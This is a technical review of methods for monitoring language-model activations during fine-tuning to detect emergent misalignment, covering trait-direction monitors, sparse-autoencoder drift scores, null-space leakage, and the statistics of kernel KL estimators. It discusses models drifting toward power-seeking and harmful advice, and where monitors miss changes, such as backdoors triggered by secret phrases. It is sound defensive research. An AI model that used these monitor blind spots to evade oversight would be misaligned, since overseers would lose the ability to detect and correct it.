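Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. To detect it, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, track seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

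They take each direction from the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, so they don't need to generate or judge responses. For each trait, they combine 30 questions with five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, which gives 150 activations on each side. Every 10 training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and record how far the average activation has moved along each direction. They divide this shift by the length of the original average activation so that models with different activation scales can be compared.

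The seven numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether the model has become dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues therefore fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) on four datasets: insecure code, a mixture with some harmful requests that were obeyed, bad medical advice, and harmless mathematics. Each run used 1,000 examples, and they trained each model on each dataset with three random seeds. At each of 624 checkpoints, the model answered 72 open-ended questions and GPT-4o graded the answers. For each model, they then trained a random forest, a standard regression method, to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The monitor raises an alarm when the prediction exceeds 6%.

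The monitor was tested on three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms at 5 of 251 safe ones. All five came from runs that later became dangerous. The table compares the monitor with others that used the same models and data but recorded different quantities.

| What the monitor records | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
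|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along an evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of past drift | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Distance moved, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

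These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. With ridge regression instead of the random forest, the seven traits had a miss rate of 16.6% and a false-alarm rate of 21.1%, which is less accurate overall than the main directions of past drift. The calibration data alone gave no clear reason to choose the random forest. The new datasets were also less varied than they sound. The number sequences never made any model dangerous, so every dangerous checkpoint came from harmful advice, and the calibration data already included bad medical advice. The labels are also noisy, because a single answer out of 72 can change a checkpoint's label from safe to dangerous.

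A further experiment gives better evidence for choosing directions. Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to each question. They then fine-tuned every model on both versions. In Llama, the harmless version moved the seven readings 72% as far as the dangerous one did, so a monitor that measured only distance would have had trouble separating them. The random forest predicted only 21% as much misalignment for the harmless version. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and had a false alarm rate of 0.9%.

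The alarm seldom gave early warning. In the 24 dangerous runs on the original test datasets, it came before the model's answers crossed the threshold in four cases, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. Its advantage is that processing 115 prompts takes much less compute than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint.

### Comparing the readings with behaviour

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan used the same trait directions alongside a behavioural test. In part of the test, 30 scenarios, each worded six ways, offer the model a chance to expand its resources or influence beyond what its task needs. Another model classifies the replies, and only declining counts as aligned. To measure the noise, Kaplan asked each model every question twice. Two sets of answers from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage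 points, and in 38 of 40 cases the difference was compatible with zero.

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions with varying shares of subtly harmful answers. The next table shows how far the model moved along the power-seeking direction, as a percentage of the movement at 100% harmful answers, and how many percentage points the share of aligned answers fell. Both are measured relative to a model fine-tuned only on correct answers.

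| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

With reasoning on, the behavioural test detected nothing until 90% of the training answers were harmful. By 75%, the activations had already moved most of the way along the chosen direction, and switching off the reasoning revealed a matching change in behaviour. The chosen direction therefore detected drift that ordinary behavioural testing missed. Activations and behaviour agreed less closely in Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. At 75% harmful answers, its power-seeking reading had reached 94% of its full shift, but the fall in aligned answers had reached only 61% of its full size.

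However, a large reading doesn't prove that a model has become harmful. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful answers, yet the model's behaviour did not become more self-interested. Kaplan concludes that a reading shows harm only when compared with one from a matched fine-tune on harmless data. Nghiem and colleagues partly address this by training their random forest on both harmless and dangerous runs and by using all seven readings together.

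Random variation between training runs also limits precision. Two runs on the same data with different seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits, while changing the selection of test prompts moved the readings by only 1–3%. For power-seeking, the seeds differed by 16%, so the 20% reading when a quarter of the training data was harmful is only slightly larger than the variation between seeds. Adding more prompts would not help, because most of the variation comes from training.

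### Filtering the drift instead of naming traits

In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) tries to avoid choosing traits. He uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and trains it on the original model. For each prompt, he subtracts the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and passes the difference through the autoencoder. He then discards the features he attributes to writing style and takes the squared length of what remains. The score is the average over 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts. It covers more than a persona vector, which measures one direction, but less than a distance over the whole activation space.

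Parekh fine-tuned four models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters on medical advice. In the main experiment, with Qwen2.5-0.5B, between 1% and 20% of the examples were harmful. At every level, the scores of contaminated models separated perfectly from those of clean ones. Harmless legal text and random tokens produced no separation. On SmolLM2-1.7B, a contaminated model scored higher than a clean one only about 82% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The rate for Qwen fell to between 82% and 86% when fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights.

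The perfect separation is hard to interpret because the score barely changes with the amount of harmful data. The average contaminated score was 3.28 standard deviations above the clean average at 1% contamination and 3.67 at 20%. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable contamination assumes that this gap grows in proportion to the harmful share, which would make it 20 times larger at 20% than at 1%. Kaplan's results are another reason for caution. At 7.5% harmful data, the power-seeking and honesty readings had moved by no more than 1% of their full shift, although his model was much larger and his method different.

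Parekh also reports that contamination below 7.5% has no visible effect on the model's output. That figure comes from 30 prompts and one method of provoking harmful answers. If 5% of answers were harmful, a sample of 30 would contain none about a fifth of the time. In the related task of separating harmful prompts from others, comparing the two models' output probabilities worked as well as CANARY.

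### Watching the silent directions

In *Zero-Direction Probing*, Amit Pandey monitors directions in which the original model's activations have no variance, rather than directions with a known meaning. If there is no activity along a direction in the reference data, any activity that later appears there must come from a change.

Let H be the table of reference activations, with n rows and d columns. Its *null space* consists of all directions v for which Hv = 0. Put k perpendicular unit vectors that span this space into the columns of a matrix $V_0$, and let $\hat H$ be the table of new activations. Pandey's main statistic is the share of their total squared length that lies in the silent directions:

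$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\|\hat H V_0\|_F^2}{\|\hat H\|_F^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. If the third entry of every reference activation is zero and a new activation is (2, 1, 0.1), its leakage is 0.01/5.01, or 0.2%.

The approach fits the theory of KL divergence, which is infinite if the new activations vary in a direction where the reference activations do not. But the paper is purely theoretical, and the approach depends on whether such silent directions exist.

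Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) provide data to check this in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They collected 10 million activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and computed the singular values, which here are proportional to the standard deviations along the main directions. In the residual stream, every singular value was more than 1% of the largest, so there was no silent direction to monitor. In the attention outputs, 25.3% of the singular values (about 1,036 of 4,096) were below 1% of the largest. The variance along these directions is less than a ten-thousandth of the largest variance, but it is not zero. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) notes that many singular values of learned representations are small but not zero, and that matrix rank is highly sensitive to noise. Pandey allows for this with a cutoff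 below which a singular value counts as zero. However, a monitor that uses a cutoff will measure some leakage even if nothing has changed.

A second problem is that small samples have no component in many directions purely by chance. In the earlier example of 1,000 random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, new draws from the same distribution would have about 76% of their squared length in directions the sample missed.

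Pandey uses random-matrix theory to derive an alarm threshold that he says needs no calibration. The derivation assumes that new activations, if nothing has changed, are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, including the supposedly silent ones, which makes the threshold roughly k/d. This threshold suits random unit vectors, where the silence is an artefact of the sample. For 10,000 of the attention outputs that Wang and colleagues measured, it would be about 25%. The quiet directions of those outputs start with less than a tenth of the squared length, so leakage could more than double without triggering an alarm. It would be better to set the threshold from fresh reference data.

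Theorem 1, one of the main theorems, also needs a correction. It states that any leakage makes the smallest eigenvalue of $\Delta H^{\top}\Delta H$ positive, where $\Delta H$ is the change in the activations. This would mean that the activations changed in every direction. A change confined to one silent direction is a counterexample, because it produces leakage but leaves the smallest eigenvalue at zero. The proof supports the statement only for the largest eigenvalue, so leakage shows only that the activations changed by at least a certain amount in some direction.

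Leakage may also have little effect on behaviour. Pandey argues that small changes confined to the silent directions barely affect the output if the model's predictions are insensitive to those directions. And the method would miss an ordinary increase in malice if the malice direction already varied in the reference data, as it would whenever some prompts evoke malice more than others.

### Changes that nobody anticipated

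Watching chosen directions can miss changes that the people choosing them didn't anticipate. Seven directions in a 4,096-dimensional space leave 4,089 dimensions unobserved. If fine-tuning moved the average activation in a random direction, the seven would capture about 0.17% of the squared distance on average. This method also tracks only averages, so it misses a change in the variances or correlations that leaves the average where it was. A backdoor that activates only on a secret phrase might not affect any of the 115 neutral prompts, and Nghiem and colleagues say their evaluation gives no guarantee against deliberately hidden backdoors.

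One argument for watching chosen directions is that real fine-tuning doesn't move activations in random directions. Across the calibration runs, one combination of the seven traits (less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking) accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the readings. In the full activation space, five directions accounted for at least 96.9% of the variation in every model. This suggests that drift occurs mostly along far fewer directions than the space has dimensions. But the data covered only four kinds of fine-tuning, so a few directions were likely to capture most of the variation anyway.

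They also have evidence that an unforeseen kind of training can show up in familiar traits. When they removed all harmful advice from the calibration data but kept the extreme-sports runs, the monitor missed only 7.6% of the harmful-advice models' dangerous checkpoints. When they removed extreme sports as well, it missed 68%. For Qwen and Gemma, the remaining calibration data contained no dangerous checkpoints. The traits can therefore generalise to new topics, but the monitor's random forest needs some dangerous examples in its training data.

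The alarm may also fail when the model or its starting point changes. A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and recalibrating it on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. On Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, it missed none even without recalibration. It never raised an alarm when fine-tuning began from a model that was already misaligned.

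Nghiem and colleagues propose their monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural evaluation, not as a replacement for one. That is a reasonable use, but evaluations run only after an alarm will not catch changes the monitor misses. To catch those, an operator also needs to run some evaluations on a fixed schedule or test the whole distribution.

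## Whether a dimension-independent rate gives a usable error

Minh's bound on the sampling error of the regularised KL falls as one over the square root of the sample size, in any number of dimensions. This rate alone doesn't tell us how large the error is with 10,000 activations. We can gauge that by putting numbers into the bound and by working out what the estimator returns when the true value is known.

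### Putting numbers into the bound

Take a Gaussian kernel, so that κ = 1, ask for 95% confidence, and let both samples have m points. Theorem 25 of Minh then puts the estimate of the Log-Det part L within

$$\frac{12}{\gamma^2}\Big(1+\frac2\gamma\Big)^2\Big(2+\frac1\gamma\Big)\Big(2+\frac2\gamma\Big)\left[\frac{10.15}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{10.15}{m}}\,\right]$$

of its true value, where 10.15 is 2 log(8/0.05). At γ = 1 the factors in front are 12, 9, 3 and 4, which multiply to 1,296. For an error of at most 0.1 nats, the square root must be about 0.1/1,296, so each sample needs about 1.7 billion points. One Gram matrix of that size would fill 23 million terabytes. At γ = 0.1 the factors are 1,200, 441, 12 and 22, their product is about 140 million, and the requirement rises to 2×10¹⁹ points.

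When γ is small, the product is close to 96/γ⁶, so the required sample grows as 1/γ¹². The companion bound on the whole regularised KL is slightly smaller because only half of L enters the KL, but it still requires about 500 million points at γ = 1.

A γ of 1 is too large to be useful anyway. With k(x,x) = 1, the eigenvalues of a covariance operator sum to at most 1, so this γ is at least as large as the total variance. It also restricts L to between 0 and 0.5. L is largest when each distribution has all its variance in one direction and the two directions are perpendicular. Then U and V each have the single eigenvalue 1, W is zero, and the formula for L gives 1 − 1/2 + log 2 − log 2 = 0.5. With 10,000 points per sample, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 43 nats. It can't rule out any value of L between 0 and 0.5 until each sample has about 68 million points.

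Santoro and Panaretos's bound, which applies to the version with uncentred covariances, is far tighter. With a kernel bounded by 1, equal sample sizes and 95% confidence, it is 34.4/(γ²√m). The table gives the number of points per sample that each bound requires for an error of 0.1 nats.

| γ | Minh, Log-Det part | Santoro and Panaretos, whole divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7×10⁹ | 1.2×10⁵ |
| 0.1 | 2×10¹⁹ | 1.2×10⁹ |
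| 0.001 | 9×10⁴² | 1.2×10¹⁷ |

The last row matters most, since γ = 0.001 is the value in Minh's own RKHS experiment, which used at most 1,000 points.

The estimates could still be accurate, because both bounds are only sufficient conditions. They hold for every pair of distributions, and their proofs combine several inequalities that are each loose in typical cases. At γ = 0.1 the two bounds differ by ten orders of magnitude, which shows how loose such a bound can be. Finding the actual error requires a separate calculation.

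### What the estimator returns when nothing has changed

The error is easiest to check when both samples come from the same distribution. The true regularised KL is then zero, so the estimator's average output, its null value, is entirely error.

Suppose that any two distinct points, from either sample, have the same kernel value, and write s for 1 minus that value. Independent high-dimensional vectors come close to this, because the distances between them are nearly all equal. Centring then simplifies every matrix in Minh's recipe. $K_{XX}$ has 1 on the diagonal and 1 − s elsewhere, so

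$$U=V=\frac sm\,J_m,\qquad W=0 .$$

U and V each have m − 1 eigenvalues equal to s/m. The two log-determinants in L cancel, which leaves

$$L=\frac{(m-1)s}{m\gamma}-\frac{(m-1)s}{m\gamma+s}=\frac{(m-1)\,s^2}{m\gamma\,(m\gamma+s)} .$$

The regularised KL contains half of this, so the null value of its Log-Det half is

$$\frac{(m-1)\,s^2}{2m\gamma\,(m\gamma+s)} .$$

A very narrow kernel makes every kernel value between distinct points practically zero, so s = 1. The median heuristic gives kernel values of about e^(−1/2) = 0.61, so s is about 0.39. With γ = 0.001, the null values in nats are:

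| Points per sample | Narrow kernel (s = 1) | Median bandwidth (s = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 7.4 |
| 100,000 | 5.0 | 0.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The mean part adds s/(mγ), which is 1 nat in the worst of these cases and much less in most.

These errors arise because each sample varies along m − 1 directions in which the other sample has no variance. The true distribution has a little variance in all of these directions and in many more, but a sample concentrates its variance in the directions its own points span. The estimator counts this mismatch between the samples as a difference between the distributions.

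With the narrow kernel, the 250-nat figure is also uninformative. It would be the same if the second sample came from a completely different distribution, provided its points were equally unlike everything else, because the matrices would be the same.

The theorem's error bound is extremely loose, but the estimate is still unusable. At γ = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the bound is more than 10¹⁸ nats. The actual error is 45 nats, still far too large for an alarm meant to catch a drift of one or two nats.

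Minh's two samples always came from different mixtures, so the experiment did not measure a null value. A second run with both samples from one mixture would have shown how much of the final estimate was error. If the coordinates had had variance 1, every point in 100 dimensions would have been completely unlike every other. The estimate, including its mean part, would then have fallen from about 546 nats at 10 points to 251 at 1,000, and would still have been dropping steeply. But Minh reports clear convergence, so the points were probably much more alike.

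### Effective dimension and leverage

A more general rule shows why equal dissimilarity is a bad case. Suppose both samples come from a distribution with covariance operator C and are large enough that their own covariance operators are close to C. Let A be the difference between the two sample operators, multiplied on both sides by $(C+\gamma I)^{-1/2}$. This multiplication is a regularised form of *whitening* that rescales a direction with variance λ to have variance λ/(λ+γ).

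For small differences the Log-Det part is about half the sum of the squared eigenvalues of A, so the Log-Det half of the KL is about a quarter of that sum. (The same whitened norm, applied to the true operators, is what Santoro and Panaretos use to prove that the divergence between different distributions grows without limit as γ shrinks.) Each sample operator is an average of m products, one per point. After whitening, the product for a point x has squared norm h(x)², where

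$$h(x)=\big\langle\varphi(x)-\bar\varphi,\;(C+\gamma I)^{-1}(\varphi(x)-\bar\varphi)\big\rangle$$

and $\bar\varphi$ is the average feature vector. Statisticians call h(x) the *leverage* of x. It is large for a point whose feature vector lies in directions where few other points have any spread. The variance of an average is 1/m of the variance of one term, and both samples contribute equally, so

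$$\text{null value}\;\approx\;\frac1{2m}\Big[\mathbb E\,h(x)^2-\sum_i\Big(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\gamma}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The average leverage is the *effective dimension*

$$N(\gamma)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\gamma},$$

roughly the number of directions whose variance exceeds γ. If all points have similar leverage and N(γ) is well above 1, the bracket is close to N(γ)², and the null value is about

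$$\frac{N(\gamma)^2}{2m}.$$

The mean part adds only N(γ)/m. The approximation needs m to be well above N(γ).

We can test this rule on the equally dissimilar points. With s = 1, the total variance is 1, spread over so many directions that every eigenvalue is far below γ, so N(0.001) is about 1/0.001 = 1,000. For m = 10,000, the rule gives 50 nats and the exact formula gives 45. For m = 1,000, the rule gives 500 nats and the exact formula gives 250, because the sample is then no larger than the effective dimension.

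Now keep the same total variance and the same γ, but let the eigenvalues be 0.608/i² for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which also sum to 1. The effective dimension is then

$$N(0.001)=\sum_{i\ge1}\frac{1}{1+i^2/608}\approx38,$$

and the null value at m = 10,000 is 38²/20,000, or about 0.07 nats. That is some 600 times smaller than for the equally dissimilar points. Minh's theorem gives the same guarantee in both cases, because it uses only κ, γ, the confidence level and the sample sizes.

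The theorem's dimension-independent rate is correct because the effective dimension N(γ) can't exceed 1/γ in any number of dimensions, but this limit is very high when γ is small. For random unit vectors in d dimensions with the linear kernel, all d eigenvalues are 1/d, every point has the same leverage, and N(γ) = d/(1+γd). With γ = 0.001 and 10,000 points per sample, the null value is about 0.004 nats in 10 dimensions, 0.4 in 100 and 31 in 4,096. As d grows indefinitely, it approaches the 45 nats of the equally dissimilar case. Dimension can therefore matter a great deal until d is well above 1/γ.

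Unequal leverage makes the error larger, because the average of h² is at least the square of the average of h. Suppose 99% of activations have a leverage of 38, as in the example with eigenvalues 0.608/i². The other 1% come from 100 rare kinds of token, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the activations for each kind resemble only one another. Each kind adds an eigenvalue of about 0.0001, and its points have a leverage of 1/(0.0001 + 0.001), or about 909. The effective dimension rises only from 38 to 47, so the simple rule gives 0.11 nats at m = 10,000. The full formula gives 0.49 nats, most of which comes from the rare tokens.

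### The unregularised Gaussian case

An exact result exists for ordinary covariance matrices without regularisation. For two samples of m Gaussian vectors in d dimensions with known means, the average KL divergence between the two fitted Gaussians, when nothing has changed, is

$$\frac{d(d+1)}{2(m-d-1)} .$$

The inverse of a sample covariance matrix is too large on average by a factor of m/(m−d−1), so $\mathrm{tr}(\hat C_2^{-1}\hat C_1)$ averages dm/(m−d−1), exceeding d by d(d+1)/(m−d−1). The log-determinants cancel on average because the samples are the same size, so the average KL estimate is half that excess, d(d+1)/(2(m−d−1)). Tumminello, Lillo and Mantegna (2007), in *Shrinkage and spectral filtering of correlation matrices*, quote this result from their earlier paper, *Kullback-Leibler distance as a measure of the information filtered from multivariate data* (2007), and stress that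 it does not depend on the true covariance matrix.

For d = 4,096 and m = 10,000, the formula gives 16,781,312/11,806, or about 1,421 nats. Sampling error alone would therefore produce more than three times the 396 nats that result from doubling all 4,096 variances. Reducing the null value to 0.1 nats takes about 84 million points per sample.

The cancellation of the log-determinants hides another large error. Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013), in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix*, show that the log-determinant of a Gaussian sample covariance matrix is too low by about

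$$-\sum_{k=1}^{d}\log\Big(1-\frac km\Big),$$

which is 985 nats for the same d and m. When the samples differ in size, the two biases no longer cancel. Suppose the operator has 100,000 reference activations and 10,000 new ones. With the reference second, the trace contributes an excess of 175, the new sample's log-determinant adds 985, and the reference's takes away 85. Half the total is about 538 nats. With the reference first, the same calculation gives about 971 nats. The larger sample should therefore go second, where the formula inverts its covariance matrix, although even a perfectly known reference would leave 493 nats.

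Fortunately, these errors are very predictable. The log-determinant in this example has a standard deviation of only about 1 nat around its biased average, so Cai and colleagues subtract the known bias, which leaves a typical error of about 1 nat. They also prove that little improvement is possible. With d/m = 0.41, no estimator can guarantee a root-mean-square error below 0.9 nats for every covariance matrix, and the error vanishes only if d/m tends to zero. When there are more dimensions than points, even knowing that the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity leaves a worst-case squared error of at least a constant times d/m.

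*Random matrix theory improved Fréchet mean of symmetric positive definite matrices* (2024) notes the same problem for distances between covariance matrices generally, where estimates that plug in the sample matrices are not consistent when the dimension is large. Couillet, Tiomoko and colleagues (2018), in *Random matrix-improved estimation of covariance matrix distances*, derive corrected estimators for a wide class of divergences that depend only on the eigenvalues of $C_1^{-1}C_2$, as the Log-Det divergence does. These corrections apply to invertible covariance matrices in finitely many dimensions, so they do not carry over directly to a Gaussian kernel's infinite-dimensional feature space. An operator could try them on raw activations or on activations projected onto a few hundred directions.

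### Choosing γ and the bandwidth

Raising γ lowers the effective dimension and with it the null value, but it also hides changes in low-variance directions.

The trade-off is steep in the example with eigenvalues 0.608/i². Suppose the new distribution, which is the first argument of the divergence, has twice the old variance in one direction. The regularised variance ratio in that direction is 1 + w, where w = λ/(λ+γ), and the Log-Det half rises by (w − log(1+w))/2. The table compares this rise for the 5th and 50th directions with the null value at m = 10,000. The fluctuation column gives the standard deviation of the null value across pairs of samples, which is about $\sum_i(\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\gamma))^2/m$ if activations are roughly Gaussian and vary independently along different directions.

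| γ | N(γ) | Null value | Fluctuation | Rise, 5th direction | Rise, 50th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.0006 | 0.00014 | 0.0085 | 0.0000015 |
| 0.001 | 38 | 0.07 | 0.0019 | 0.144 | 0.0085 |
| 0.00001 | 387 | 7.5 | 0.019 | 0.153 | 0.144 |

At γ = 0.1, a doubling in the 50th direction adds about a hundredth of the fluctuation, so no threshold could detect it. At γ = 0.00001, it adds nearly eight times the fluctuation. A doubling in the 5th direction is much easier to detect at γ = 0.001, where it adds about 76 times the fluctuation, than at the smallest γ, where it adds 8 times.

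The table also shows how a badly biased estimate can make a good test. At γ = 0.00001 the null value is about fifty times the size of either change, so the estimate is badly misleading as a measure of the amount of drift. But the null value is nearly the same each time, so a threshold set by shuffling can still detect the change.

The best γ depends on where the change is, which the operator doesn't know in advance, so Santoro and Panaretos run their test at seven values of γ from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹. They find that the power gained clearly outweighs the power lost by correcting for multiple tests. This approach suits a yes-or-no alarm but does not produce a single estimate in nats.

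The bandwidth σ involves a similar compromise, since Santoro and Panaretos warn that too large a bandwidth can smooth over real differences and too small a one can amplify noise. For equally distant points with m = 1,000 and γ = 0.001, the median bandwidth gives a null value of 55 nats, twice that bandwidth gives 6.2, and five times gives 0.19. But a wider kernel also reduces the divergence that real differences produce. Once σ is much larger than the distances between points, the Gaussian kernel is close to $1-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2$, and its covariance operator is close to the ordinary covariance matrix divided by σ². Doubling σ then has the same effect on the Log-Det part as multiplying γ by four. The divergence also loses most of its sensitivity to changes other than those in the ordinary means and covariances, and detecting those other changes was the reason for using a Gaussian kernel.

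### The effective dimension of real activations

Whether a null value is closer to 0.07 or 45 nats depends on the spectrum of the activations' covariance operator. A finite Gram matrix, the obvious source for estimating that spectrum, gives a biased estimate. In the equally dissimilar example with s = 1 and γ = 0.001, the true effective dimension is about 1,000, but the Gram matrix of 1,000 points gives 500. Substituting 500 for N in N²/(2m) would predict a null value of 125 nats, half the actual one.

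Measures of dimension that do not involve γ have the same weakness. One popular measure is the *participation ratio*, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, which equals d when all d eigenvalues are equal. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is highly biased in small samples. For random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, an uncentred sample of 1,000 gives a participation ratio of about 804, and a sample of 200 gives about 191. The paper proposes a corrected estimator, whose value did not change with sample size when applied to brain recordings and to a large language model's activations.

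For the uncentred operator, the bias comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix. The sum of the operator's squared eigenvalues is the average squared kernel value between two independent points, but the Gram-matrix estimate also includes each point paired with itself. Leaving out these diagonal entries removes the bias from the estimate of that sum, as it does for MMD.

Entropies of the spectrum are harder to repair. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* tested the sample sizes used in practice, which are usually below 10,000 because larger samples take too much computation. Scores converged when the kernel's feature vectors had a bounded number of dimensions, but with a Gaussian kernel they did not reach the value for the full distribution. The equally dissimilar points are the extreme case, since with s = 1 the order-1 score equals the number of points, however many there are.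 The paper instead targets a truncated version of the score, to which kernel approximations that need less computation do converge. Fixing γ similarly replaces a quantity that nobody can estimate with a coarser one that can be estimated from a large enough sample.

The same caution applies to claims about language models. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) computed the spectrum of activations at three layers of a Qwen and a Llama model and found that the singular values fall to near zero after the first 50 to 140 dimensions. It concludes that the vast majority of the activation space has no effect on meaning. But it used only 200 prompts, and n points give at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, which limits any dimension estimate based on the spectrum, as *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out. If each prompt supplied one activation, at least 3,897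 of Llama's 4,096 directions would have shown no variance, whatever the model was like. The singular values do fall before the 199th dimension, so the variance is probably somewhat concentrated. Still, with 10 million activations from the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found no singular value below 1% of the largest.

Models also differ widely in how many directions account for most of the variance in their activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted the principal components needed to explain 50–90% of it. One or two are enough in the middle layers of models that have very large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where individual entries reach about 8,000. Models whose activations grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, need hundreds at every depth. *DOTResize* (2025) found that Mistral-7B needs far fewer directions than Llama-3.1-8B to reach 99% of the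 variance in many early layers, although both models have a width of 4,096.

A model with one dominant direction would have a low null value. If that direction held practically all the variance and the activations were Gaussian along it, a kernel with the median bandwidth would have N(0.001) of about 7, and the null value would be well below 1 nat with 1,000 points. But the distances between activations would depend almost entirely on that direction, so the divergence would hardly respond to changes in the others. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation can fix that, though it also raises the effective dimension and the null value.

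A single number also can't describe a layer at every bandwidth. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how models represent time horizons, measured the local dimension of activations from the distances between near neighbours, and the effective rank of all the activations together. In five of the seven models, local dimension fell with depth while effective rank rose. Narrow kernels depend mainly on local structure and wide ones on the overall spread, so the layer with the lowest null value at one bandwidth may not have the lowest at another. The study also found that text about distant horizons had a higher local dimension than text about near ones in every model, which suggests that the null value can also vary with the subject of the traffic.

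Because the null value varies this much, measuring it is safer than predicting it. An operator can repeatedly split the reference activations at random into two samples and compute the divergence between them, using the monitor's kernel and γ. The sample sizes must also match the monitor's. For equally dissimilar points with s = 1 and γ = 0.001, the null value is 83 nats for two samples of 5,000 and 45 nats for two samples of 10,000. If the monitor compares samples of 10,000, halving a reference set of 10,000 would therefore give a baseline nearly twice as high as it should be.

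## Whether the guarantees survive non-Gaussian activations

An operator who measures the null value on reference activations doesn't need to know their distribution. However, whether the error bounds apply to activations with outliers and clusters depends mostly on the kernel.

### Bounded and unbounded kernels

Minh's error bounds require a bounded kernel but don't assume a particular distribution. With a Gaussian kernel, they therefore hold even for heavy-tailed activations with infinite variance, and they are as loose as they are for Gaussian activations. The theorem also assumes that the kernel is fixed before the data are collected, so an operator who uses the median heuristic should use older data to compute the median distance.

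With the linear kernel, the regularised KL exists whenever the variances are finite, and the estimate converges to it as the number of samples grows. But Minh's theorem, which bounds the error at a given sample size, assumes a bounded kernel. The linear kernel is unbounded even on Gaussian data, because a Gaussian vector has no maximum length, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Rescaling every activation to the same length would restore the assumption. But for vectors with 4,096 entries of typical size 1, the factors in front of the sampling terms in Theorem 25 would multiply to about 4.5×10²³ at γ = 1, so the guarantee would be useless in practice.

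### Spikes, clusters and sparse features

An *outlier dimension* is a coordinate that takes extreme values for most inputs. A *massive activation* is an extreme value that appears only for particular tokens. Researchers had documented outlier dimensions by 2022 and massive activations by 2024, and recent models still have both.

*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found outlier dimensions in the last layer of many language models and traced them to the models' tendency to predict frequent words. An extreme coordinate need not have high variance, since a constant value changes only the mean. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured the variance directly in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The coordinate with the most variance accounted for about 9% of the total on average, and between 1% and 17%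 in individual models.

Massive activations can be much larger. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add a huge value to a few coordinates, the residual stream carries it through the middle layers, and blocks near the end cancel it. A token's position is the main trigger. In all seven models, over 98% of vocabulary items produced a spike when they came first in the text. Full stops and newlines can also produce one.

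In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the spike to a single entry of the normalised input to an early feed-forward network. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, where spikes reach about 400, that entry was 8.8 for the first token and all the others were below 2 in magnitude. They found the same mechanism in six models with up to 32 billion parameters.

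Spike sizes vary widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found a maximum of only 30–40 in Llama-3-8B, compared with about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Sun and colleagues did find first-token spikes in Llama 3 8B, so the two studies may have recorded different tokens. Spike size also depends on training. Sun and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-parameter models and found that the largest activation was 3,818 with standard settings, 12,275 without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 520 with an extra normalisation step. All three models predicted text about equally well, so a large change in the spikes need not mean a large change in ability.

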